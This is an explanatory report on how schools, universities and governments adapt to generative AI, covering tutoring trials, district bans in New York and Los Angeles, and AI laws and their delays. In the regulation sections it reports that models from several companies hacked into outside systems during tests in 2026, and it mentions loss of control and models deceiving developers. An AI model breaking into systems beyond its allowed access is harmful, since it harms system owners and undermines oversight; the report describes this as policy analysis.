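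Williamson warns in Code Acts in Education that AI companies may fill the gap left by weak academic research. Google already runs trials of its own tutors, and OpenAI has built tools for measuring how well students learn with ChatGPT. Companies can afford large randomised trials, which are better evidence than most of the studies in the meta-analyses, but the companies also decide which products and questions to test.

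### Trials of models that have since been replaced

By one measure, evidence on chatbots arrived quickly. Bastani and colleagues posted their results in July 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published them in mid-2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Calculator researchers needed eight to ten years to reach a dependable answer about the effects of a few months of use. But one trial in one school is much less evidence than Hembree's 79 studies, and four years after ChatGPT's release the Stanford reviewers still could not say which kinds of help work reliably. Evidence on long-term effects is still missing, since the longest delay before a test mentioned in the Stanford summaries is 45 days, in Barcaui's study.

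Even a quick trial can be about an old model by the time people read it.

| Trial | AI tested | Released | Results published | A leading public model by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, first version | GPT-4 | March 2023 | July 2024 | GPT-4o |
| Bastani and colleagues, journal version | GPT-4 | March 2023 | mid-2025 | OpenAI o3 |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2026 | GPT-5.2 or later |
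| Sungu and colleagues | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 2026 | GPT-5.2 or later |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2026 | GPT-5.2 or later |

Reviews add a further delay. The newest OpenAI model that Walker and colleagues name in their review is GPT-5, but OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by the time the review appeared in November 2026.

Students probably use a chatbot's help in similar ways from one model to the next. The Turkish students copied answers that were wrong half the time, so students with a more accurate chatbot have even more reason to copy. The practice records that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed also suggest that copying is not limited to one trial or one model. A school can reasonably expect many pupils to use a chatbot to do their graded homework if it will do the work for them.

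Findings about the quality of GPT-4's help may not apply to newer models. GPT-4 needed a teacher's solution to each problem to give reliably sound hints, but a model that solves school maths reliably would not. Students who want to understand a problem could then get a correct explanation whenever they asked. This may partly explain why immediate answers worked well in Cao's trial with GPT-5, though that trial also differed in its subject, students and incentives, which could explain the result instead.

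*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, perhaps because college tasks rarely needed the better model. But the studies differed in many other ways, which could hide a real difference, and both models are now old.

Safeguards that worked under supervision may not work at home. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and an assistant made sure that nobody opened another website. Google and OpenAI now offer study modes that guide students instead of just giving them answers, but students at home can leave the study mode and ask an ordinary chatbot. That will become more tempting as ordinary chatbots improve.

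Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein suggest that universities organise their changes around ways of teaching rather than particular tools. The same advice could help researchers choose questions whose answers last longer, such as whether students should attempt a task before they see the AI's suggestions. Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with 97 American graduate students, who wrote hints for fixing faulty computer code. Those who had to write their own hint first ended up with better hints than those who worked without AI, but they did no better on the test afterwards.

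## How schools have responded to generative AI

Schools had to decide what to do about chatbots before the first trials of them were published. In most American schools, teachers and students began using the tools without waiting for a decision. Training came later, followed by written rules.

### Use, training and rules

According to Campos and Singleton's survey of principals, by June 2025 teachers at 90% of schools were using generative AI and staff at 64% had received some training on it, while 58% of schools had no written policy. So in at least a quarter of schools, teachers were using AI although nobody on the staff had received any training.

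The principals' figures for earlier years are less reliable. Their 6% for June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, is probably too high, and their figure of about 20% of schools for June 2023 may be too low. *Addressing the Reality Gap* (Fournier and Łodzikowski, 2026) cites a survey in which 18% of teachers said they used AI for work in autumn 2023. At that rate, a school with 30 teachers would have had about five users, and very few schools would have had none. Even if use grew over the summer and users clustered in certain schools, 20% in June looks low. Many principals may not have known that their teachers were using AI.

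The training figure is generous because it counts any school where at least one staff member had any training. Students got less help. Fournier and Łodzikowski, one of whom works for a company that sells teaching software, cite surveys from 2025 in which only 35% of district leaders said they provided AI training for students. More than 80% of students said no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use AI.

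Few schools banned AI. In the principals' survey, 48% said their school actively encouraged students to use it for learning, with clear rules, and 46% said their school discouraged it without banning it, which leaves about 6% that prohibited it. At most 42% of schools had a written policy, so some of the "clear rules" must have been unwritten. Lessons had changed little. According to 88% of principals, AI never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching, and 76% of schools had no licence for an AI tutoring product. Principals thought students mostly used AI for homework help and drafting essays.

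### Richer and poorer schools

Campos and Singleton combined seven measures into an index of how far each school had integrated AI: written policy, encouragement of student use, teachers' use, the principal's own use, plans for the next three years, tutoring licences and staff training. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower. The score was 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of disadvantage, enough to move an average school from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The gaps between sectors were larger. Private schools scored about 0.4 standard deviations below ordinary public schools, and charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, scored 0.23 to 0.33 below.

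District size accounted for roughly a third of the gap between richer and poorer public schools, as the study's model would suggest, while spending per pupil explained almost none of it. The obstacles that principals named, such as cost, student misuse and teachers' lack of skill, did not predict which schools had integrated AI. Schools where the principal believed AI had improved learning scored about half a standard deviation higher, though the belief could be a cause or an effect of the higher scores.

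The index is a flawed measure of adaptation because five of its seven parts go up when a school uses more AI or plans to. A school that thought carefully about chatbots, kept them away from young children and moved essay writing into class would get a low score. This may partly explain the scores of private schools, which Campos and Singleton acknowledge could reflect different priorities. But the gaps also appeared when Campos and Singleton counted only policies, training and tutoring licences, so poorer schools seem to have had less support.

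### New York City's changes of course

New York City has the largest school district in the United States, and its officials have changed course on chatbots several times. The education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in December 2022, within weeks of its release, at schools' request, according to Government Technology. In Chalkbeat's January 2023 article *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, a spokesperson cited harm to learning and concerns about safety and accuracy. Students could still use ChatGPT on their phones or at home, and schools could request access to study it. Los Angeles also blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed.

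The New York block lasted about five months. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, published in May 2023, schools chancellor David Banks wrote that initial caution had been justified but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students, who would need to understand it at work. He had consulted technology companies and teachers already using AI, and he described a Queens middle school where students asked ChatGPT questions and then checked its answers. He had no trial results to draw on, because the first from the Turkish high school came more than a year later.

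In October 2023 the district announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach (Klein, 2023, *180 Degree Turn*). It did not publish its first general guidance until 24 March 2026, almost three years after the block ended. New York City Public Schools (2026) described a "traffic light" system that encouraged some uses, such as brainstorming, and prohibited others, such as grading and counselling. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*), almost all student use fell into the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers.

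Parents and teachers objected strongly. The department received nearly 6,500 comments on the draft, Chalkbeat reported, and more than half of the City Council signed a call for a moratorium. In April the city put a planned AI high school on hold (The Star, *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash*, 2026). The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted in May that "we missed the mark" (Chalkbeat, *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails*, 2026). His department postponed the final guidance in June, and in July he asked schools to stop buying software until the guidance was ready (Chalkbeat, *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*, 2026).

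On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI up to eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Its rules differ considerably from those of the first block.

| | Block announced in January 2023 | Rules for the 2026–27 school year |
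|---|---|---|
| What they cover | ChatGPT | All software in which students use generative AI |
| Which students | All, on school devices and networks | All up to grade 8; limited use in grades 9 to 12 |
| Exceptions | Schools could request access | Disabilities, English learners, career courses, five high school pilots |
| Teachers | Blocked on school devices and networks | May use approved tools for planning, but not for grading |

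Kamar Samuels writes in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that the age limit exists because AI software can interfere with the human contact and hands-on learning that young children need. High school students must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it goes wrong. At most 50,000 of them can join the pilots, which mostly involve short sessions. For example, students in the Quill pilot use the reading and writing program for 15 minutes a week. A coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts will recommend longer-term rules in April 2027.

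### Los Angeles and Utah

Los Angeles, the second-largest district, also loosened its rules after its first block and then tightened them. By August 2023 its superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. In March 2024 the district launched its own AI platform, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The company behind it went bankrupt, and a whistleblower raised concerns about student data. Students aged 13 or over could still use approved AI tools if they had taken lessons in digital citizenship and read the district's policy (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

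That ended the same day as New York's announcement. According to The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026), Los Angeles officials said that software now blocked all generative AI tools on students' school laptops and tablets, which surprised even the school board. The block covers about 378,000 students for the school year. The district said it needed time to review classroom AI use and safeguards. A committee on the subject first met that day, so the block came before it had any findings. LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported mixed reactions from education experts and students.

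Utah had no requirements for AI in schools when lawmakers took up the matter, according to Route Fifty's *From phones, to school-issued laptops and AI* (2026). In March 2026 the legislature passed *H.B. 273*, under which the state board of education writes a model policy on AI and classroom technology and districts write their own policies to match. Wallgren (2026) explains that the law largely prohibits screen time in class from kindergarten to third grade. It also lets high schools offer a course in which students can experiment with AI.

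The law's sponsor, Ariel Defay, wanted children to learn reading and arithmetic first and use more technology as they got older, according to Route Fifty's *Fewer phones and more books* (2026). England's schools eventually adopted a similar sequence for calculators. The law took effect in July 2026, but KSL's *Utah's 'tip of the spear' strategy* reports that districts have a year to adapt before full implementation in 2027–28, almost five years after ChatGPT's release.

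### The argument for going slowly

Some supporters of these restrictions don't want to keep AI out of schools permanently. Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026) takes its title from a district leader who wanted to know how AI tools might help or harm students before introducing them. He and his team audited screen time and sorted their teaching methods by how well each would stand up to AI.

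The article's first reason is the risk that students will let chatbots do their thinking. Its newest evidence comes from Estonia, which in 2025 trained teachers and gave students in the last two years of secondary school a version of ChatGPT designed to support reasoning instead of just answering. After a year, teachers reported saving 1.8 hours a week on administration, and 44% said the tool had helped them move from delivering knowledge towards teaching critical thinking. But 73.4% agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it.

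Students were lukewarm about the platform. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning that the share of users who would discourage others from using it was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who would recommend it. Many students said they now asked AI before asking a teacher. The survey had no comparison group, and students also had ordinary chatbots at home, so it can't show that the Estonian tool caused the problem. Estonia's results are also awkward evidence for waiting, since Brookings could cite them only because the country had moved quickly and surveyed its teachers and students.

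The other two reasons are more practical. First, schools can restrict students' use while keeping applications with clearer benefits, such as translation, help for pupils with disabilities and tools that assist tutors. New York and Utah both made such exceptions. Second, many parents don't trust technology companies. Utah had audited its schools' software and found that half of the products did not comply with student data privacy agreements. A school that brings in AI against parents' wishes may spend more time on the dispute than the tool saves.

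Critics say schools that are slow to adopt AI will leave children unprepared to work with it. Brookings replies that students must learn to think before they use tools that can do that work for them. This reply is stronger for young children, who have years before they need to use AI at work, than for 17-year-olds, whom the Los Angeles block also covers.

### Exams and assignments

Chatbots caused the most immediate trouble for take-home work, because teachers can no longer assume that the student wrote it. Supervised exams were much less affected because exam boards already kept connected devices out of the room. The boards could leave written exams unchanged and concentrate on coursework. An exam that excludes chatbots gives teachers no reason to bring them into lessons, unlike the AP calculus exam, which requires graphing calculators.

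Universities depend more on essays and projects, so they had more to change. Binkowski and Hopkins (2026), in *The University AI Didn't Replace*, describe four levels of response. At the lowest, a university discourages or bans AI in assessment and relies heavily on supervised exams. At the next, individual lecturers try new tasks without much guidance or credit. At the two higher levels, the university redesigns courses across the institution, first with clear policies and training and then with AI as part of ordinary study. Binkowski and Hopkins think many universities are still at one of the two lower levels.

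Their own university, Macquarie in Sydney, offers examples of three kinds of change:

- Some assignments now have their own rules on AI. In an introductory statistics course with about 1,200 students a session, each student analyses a different dataset and makes a poster. They may use AI for the charts and layout but must interpret the results themselves.
- Other courses assess work as it develops. One combines a portfolio and reflective writing over several weeks with an oral exam.
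- Marketing students pitch a product and then answer questions about it, so a student who doesn't understand the pitch is likely to be found out.

Binkowski and Hopkins do not report whether students learned more, or cheated less, after these changes. They also describe colleagues' work at their own university and favour more use of AI. Their framework unfairly treats supervised exams as a sign of backwardness. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot's harm to learning showed up only in an exam that students took without help.

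Australia's university regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, has been developing guidelines to help universities accommodate AI tools in their assessments. Binkowski and Hopkins say it is not yet clear whether universities will use them to redesign courses or only to make small changes. Redesigning a course takes a lecturer far more time than setting a traditional assignment, and universities have mostly not changed the rules that determine whether that time counts toward workload and promotion.

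Other surveys also suggest that change has been slow to reach teaching. Fournier and Łodzikowski cite a UNESCO survey from September 2025 in which 19% of higher education institutions had a formal AI policy and another 42% were developing guidance. Atherton, Descamps and colleagues surveyed 90 American scientists in autumn 2025 for *Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching* (2026). Of these, 64% said their institution had a strategic initiative on AI, but only 8% said their department had one. All of them had won an award that recognises teaching as well as research, so ordinary departments may be further behind.

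### Failing to settle, or learning by trying

School officials in New York and Los Angeles blocked chatbots, allowed them and blocked them again within four years. One interpretation is that they never settled on a position and reacted to whoever was most worried at the time. New York's first block followed requests from schools, its withdrawal followed talks with technology companies and enthusiastic teachers, and the 2026 moratorium followed protests. Samuels introduced both the permissive draft in March and the moratorium in September, so a change of leadership can't explain that reversal. New York did not publish results from its own classrooms at any of these points. Los Angeles first blocked AI before its committee had done any work, and its new rule resembles the old one except that it covers more tools.

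On the other interpretation, the districts were learning. New York's 2026 rules are much more specific than a block on one website. They vary by students' age, separate teachers' use from students', and last one year, with a review before they expire. Los Angeles had seen its own AI platform fail. By 2026 there was also evidence, unavailable in 2023, that students learn less when a chatbot does their practice for them. Reich advised schools to call their AI policies experiments, and a one-year moratorium with pilots comes close to that.

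So far, the first interpretation better fits the 2023 changes, which came too early for anyone to have learned much. The 2026 changes are harder to judge, because officials can respond to parents and to evidence at the same time, and 6,500 comments are also information about how a policy is going. But pressure from parents could also stop a district from acting on what it learns. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district tries to lift its restrictions as easily as it did in 2023, and some campaigners already want New York to extend its ban to high schools.

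New York's report in April 2027 will be the first useful test of whether the district is learning. A district that is learning would publish the pilots' results, compare them with those of similar classes that did not take part, and change its rules in response, even if the results are unwelcome. The pilots are poorly designed for such a comparison. Any high school may apply and officials judge each application separately, so the schools that take part may be keener or better organised than the rest. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery, which would give a fair comparison with little extra effort. Fifteen minutes a week is also little time to use a tool, and the report is due before the school year ends, so it may find no effect even if a tool works. Campaigners have already complained that the policy has no clear measures for judging the tools.

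If the districts are learning, each later revision should also be smaller than the last, perhaps moving the age limit by a year or two or adding or removing particular products. Another swing between a full ban and general permission would suggest that they are not learning. Repeating the principals' survey with the same wording would show whether other schools follow the same pattern, especially if it also asked why a school had changed its rules and whether its assignments had changed with them.

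Los Angeles could test whether its block works by using Rismanchian's comparison of easily copied maths problems with harder-to-copy ones, in homework and in supervised tests. If its students do as badly on the easily copied problems in supervised tests as students in similar districts without a block, the copying is probably happening at home on other devices. A district that learns by trying would then drop the block or replace it with something that addresses copying on homework, such as more writing and practice in class.

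## How long governments take to make rules

A school district can block a chatbot within weeks, as New York City did after ChatGPT's release. Governments usually need years to pass a law about a new technology, and companies may then have years more before they must obey it.

Economists studied such delays long before AI, mostly in decisions about interest rates and taxes. They call the time a government takes to act the inside lag, and the time the action takes to affect the economy the outside lag. A central bank can raise interest rates at a single meeting, but prices may take a year or more to respond. A tax cut may wait months for a vote and then reach people's pay within weeks. In 1948 Milton Friedman also separated the time it takes to see that action is needed from the time it takes to act.

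Legislators often set technology laws to take effect long after passing them, so the time from problem to effect needs a finer division for these laws. The steps are noticing a problem, deciding what to do, putting the decision into force and seeing its effect. The inside lag and the rule lag both cover everything up to the day the rule comes into force.

### What lengthens and shortens each step

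Governments need evidence to notice a problem, and AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Officials can't act on warnings they never see, so requiring companies to report incidents can help governments notice problems sooner.

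Governments take longer to decide on a rule when the legislature sits for only part of the year, when officials must consult widely, or when a governor wants a different bill. A crisis speeds up the decision because delay starts to look worse than a flawed rule. An existing law in another jurisdiction also speeds it up because legislators can copy its definitions instead of arguing over new ones.

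To put a law into force, a government needs staff and technical guidance, and companies need time to prepare. Using an existing agency helps. New York, for example, placed its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already regulated banks and insurers. Lawsuits can also delay a law at this stage. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump ordered federal agencies on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York's governor still signed the state's AI law eight days later.

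### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it 38 months later, in June 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or marking students' work. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had not covered.

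The act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The bans started in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were to follow in August 2026, but in autumn 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to make sure companies had the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply.

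The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

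The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to delay part of it. The delay may make future deadlines less effective. Companies that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained little over those that waited, so all of them have a reason to wait next time.

### California and New York

California's legislature took up its first bill on the most powerful AI models, SB 1047, in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to take safety measures before training a model, be able to shut it down completely and hire independent auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and said any framework must keep pace with the technology. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they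 reported in June 2025.

The replacement, SB 53, moved faster. Its sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, and let employees raise concerns without punishment.

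The bill passed quickly in part because legislators weakened it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of which developers the law covers.

Many companies were already doing much of what remained. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. That helps explain how developers could be ready three months after Newsom signed.

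New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that version as banning the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on 19 December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

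The rewrite had to wait for the legislature to return in January. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the act uses California's language for safety frameworks and the same revenue and computing thresholds. Fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours. Copying California made it easier to follow both laws, but any mistake in California's definitions now applies in both states.

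Of the two laws, only California's has been in force long enough to cause a dispute. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported in February that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied and that the wording of its own safety framework was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Because the law holds each company to the framework it wrote, a company can lower its legal risk by writing a vaguer one.

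### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed by early August that their models had got into outside systems during tests, so the response took about two months.

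*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor check that this monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board oversees both. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding, and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

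It also came without dates. On 15 October the administration's AI task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The companies accepted deadlines on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
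|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

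### Months for each step

| Step | EU high-risk rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | no clear start | 14 | 27 | no clear start |
| Deciding | 38 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Putting into force | 42 (originally 26) | 3 | 9 | 3 to 4 |
| Seeing the effect, up to the first official report | not begun | 12 | 12 | no date |

For California and New York, the noticing period runs from ChatGPT's release to the first bill. This is the least reliable row because legislators may have worried about AI earlier or for other reasons. California's 20 months of deciding include the time spent on SB 1047, while SB 53 alone took nine months. New York's 13 months of deciding end with the final text.

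The voluntary accord was by far the fastest, and it includes the outside auditors that Newsom's veto and the later concessions kept out of California law. But nobody can fine a company for breaking it, and it covers only the six companies that signed, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

Binding laws vary widely in the penalties they carry. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned use of AI. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that faces the law's strictest duties. Those companies probably worry more about an investigation or a whistleblower's evidence than about the fine.

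Laws are also harder to abandon. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July and eight more in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". An executive order followed that October. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress had passed no comparable law by the time the companies signed the new accord.

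### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

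AI laws so far show how hard it is to act early. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for the kind of model that became the main concern eighteen months later. California's legislators made a similar mistake when they narrowed SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, and to report a model deceiving them only if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026 may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-ins.

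These cases offer less evidence that acting late is hard. The White House responded to the 2026 incidents within two months, but it asked only for teams, auditors and meetings, which companies can add without redesigning or withdrawing a product. The EU amended its act quickly, but it changed only a timetable. None of these governments has yet tried to make companies change AI systems that millions of people already rely on. American schools' long attachment to the TI-84 calculator better illustrates what Collingridge feared.

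### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem, a term in the title of a 2011 book by the American law professor Gary Marchant and colleagues. Nagar and Eaves (2026) apply the idea to AI in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* They cite research by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months.

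At that rate, the length of tasks AI could do grew more than fortyfold in the 38 months between the EU's proposal and adoption of the act. It grew about tenfold in the 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 until SB 53 took effect, and about 2.4-fold in the nine months that SB 53 alone took. These figures give some idea of how different the models may be by the time a law applies to them, though a law doesn't become ten times as outdated when AI can do tasks ten times as long.

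How quickly a law becomes outdated depends on what it regulates. A duty to publish a safety framework makes sense for any model, however capable. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations becomes outdated faster, because better training methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will also cross the threshold, including some the legislators did not have in mind.

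Much of the delay in the table also had little to do with how fast AI was advancing. The RAISE Act waited six months for the governor's signature, then three more for its amendments. The EU was waiting for standards. SB 53 shows that a state legislature can pass a modest AI law in nine months when it has a draft to work from and companies don't fight it too hard.

Older laws still apply to a technology that has no law of its own. Nagar and Eaves describe a 2024 study in which American social media platforms took down deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, which no specific law covered. Older laws can protect the wrong person, here the owner of the photograph rather than the person in it. A new law doesn't guarantee protection either. China passed rules on deepfakes in 2022 but often applied them poorly.

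### When delay is useful

Some delay may make laws better. Mistakes in early rules can be hard to correct, since companies build their procedures around the rules and other governments copy them. Critics of SB 1047 said its requirement for a complete shutdown was technically infeasible. California spent the year after the veto getting expert advice, then passed a law that New York was willing to follow.

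Supporters of SB 1047 think that year's delay did harm. After OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI told Mission Local that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such losses of control. His group sponsored SB 53, so he is not neutral, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have caught the problem. But the bill's audits would have started in 2026, the year of the incidents, so they could plausibly have helped.

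Governments can limit the harm from early mistakes by setting a date to reconsider the law. Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, much as New York City's moratorium on pupils' AI use ends after one year. Under a review clause, the law stays in force but officials must regularly report on whether to change it. California chose a review clause for its frontier AI law, so its technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this as evidence that the state designed the law to change over time.

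Even with the review, updating the law could take almost two years. Suppose a new training method makes the computing threshold useless in February 2027, just after the department's first report. The next report would come by January 2028. If legislators then moved as fast as they did with SB 53, the governor would sign the change in September 2028 and it would take effect in January 2029. Letting the attorney general update the definition, a power legislators removed from the bill, could have cut the delay to months. New York's new office can at least add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

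A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law ends if they do nothing. But companies may put off spending on compliance if they expect the rules to lapse.

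## Estimating how long adaptation takes

Researchers surveyed schools about each tool at a different stage of its spread, so their speeds are hard to compare. The share of American public schools online rose from 35% in 1994 to 98% in 2000, while the share of high school maths classes using graphing calculators rose from 40% in 1993 to 77% in 2000. The internet clearly spread faster, but the raw percentages don't show how much faster. Fitting a growth curve to each tool's figures can put both on one scale.

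### The S-shaped curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. A few enthusiasts start using the tool, growth speeds up as other people see it working, and then it slows because only the most reluctant are left. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the share of American corn land that farmers planted with hybrid seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

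share of users in year t = L ÷ (1 + e^−(a + k × t))

L is the ceiling, the share of people who will eventually use the tool. The growth rate k sets how steeply the curve climbs, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later.

Suppose that everybody adopts the tool in the end, so L is 100%. Dividing the share of users by the share of non-users gives the odds. At 90% the odds are 9, and at 10% they are 1/9. On a logistic curve the odds grow by the same factor every year, and k is the natural logarithm of that factor, so two surveys are enough to find it:

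k = (ln of the later odds − ln of the earlier odds) ÷ years between the surveys

Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so the rise takes 4.39 ÷ k years. The odds of a school being online were 35 ÷ 65 = 0.54 in 1994 and 98 ÷ 2 = 49 in 2000. The logarithms of these odds are −0.62 and 3.89, a difference of 4.51. Dividing that by six years gives a k of about 0.75, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.8 years.

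The table repeats the calculation with survey results from NCES, Campos and Singleton and Horizon Research.

| What spread | Surveys | Change | k | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools online | 1994 and 2000 | 35% → 98% | 0.75 | 5.8 |
| Classrooms and other instructional rooms online | 1994 and 2001 | 3% → 87% | 0.77 | 5.7 |
| Schools where teachers use generative AI | 2023 and 2025 | 20% → 90% | 1.79 | 2.5 |
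| High school maths classes using graphing calculators | 1993 and 2000 | 40% → 77% | 0.23 | 19 |

By these figures, AI spread through schools more than twice as fast as the internet and nearly eight times as fast as graphing calculators. Only the comparison with the internet is roughly right.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation relies on only two surveys and assumes that everyone eventually adopts the tool and that growth is smooth. The internet is the best test case because NCES asked schools about it nearly every year. The next table compares the calculated curve for instructional rooms with what schools reported.

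| Year | Rooms online, according to the curve | Rooms online, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13% | 14% |
| 1998 | 40% | 51% |
| 2000 | 76% | 77% |
| 2003 | 97% | 93% |
| 2005 | 99% | 94% |

The curve misses a burst of wiring around 1998 and the stall just above 90%, but its overall pace is close to that in the yearly surveys, which put the climb from 10% to 90% at a little over six years. But using only the 1994 and 2005 surveys would have given 7.8 years. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors near the top of the curve. If the true share of schools online in 2000 was 97% or 99%, both within the survey's margin of error, the estimate becomes 6.4 or 5.1 years.

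The result for graphing calculators is implausible. A curve that passes through 40% in 1993 and takes 19 years to climb from 10% to 90% must have reached 10% in early 1985. Casio released the first handheld graphing calculator that year, so the curve implies that a tenth of high school maths classes were using the device when it had barely gone on sale.

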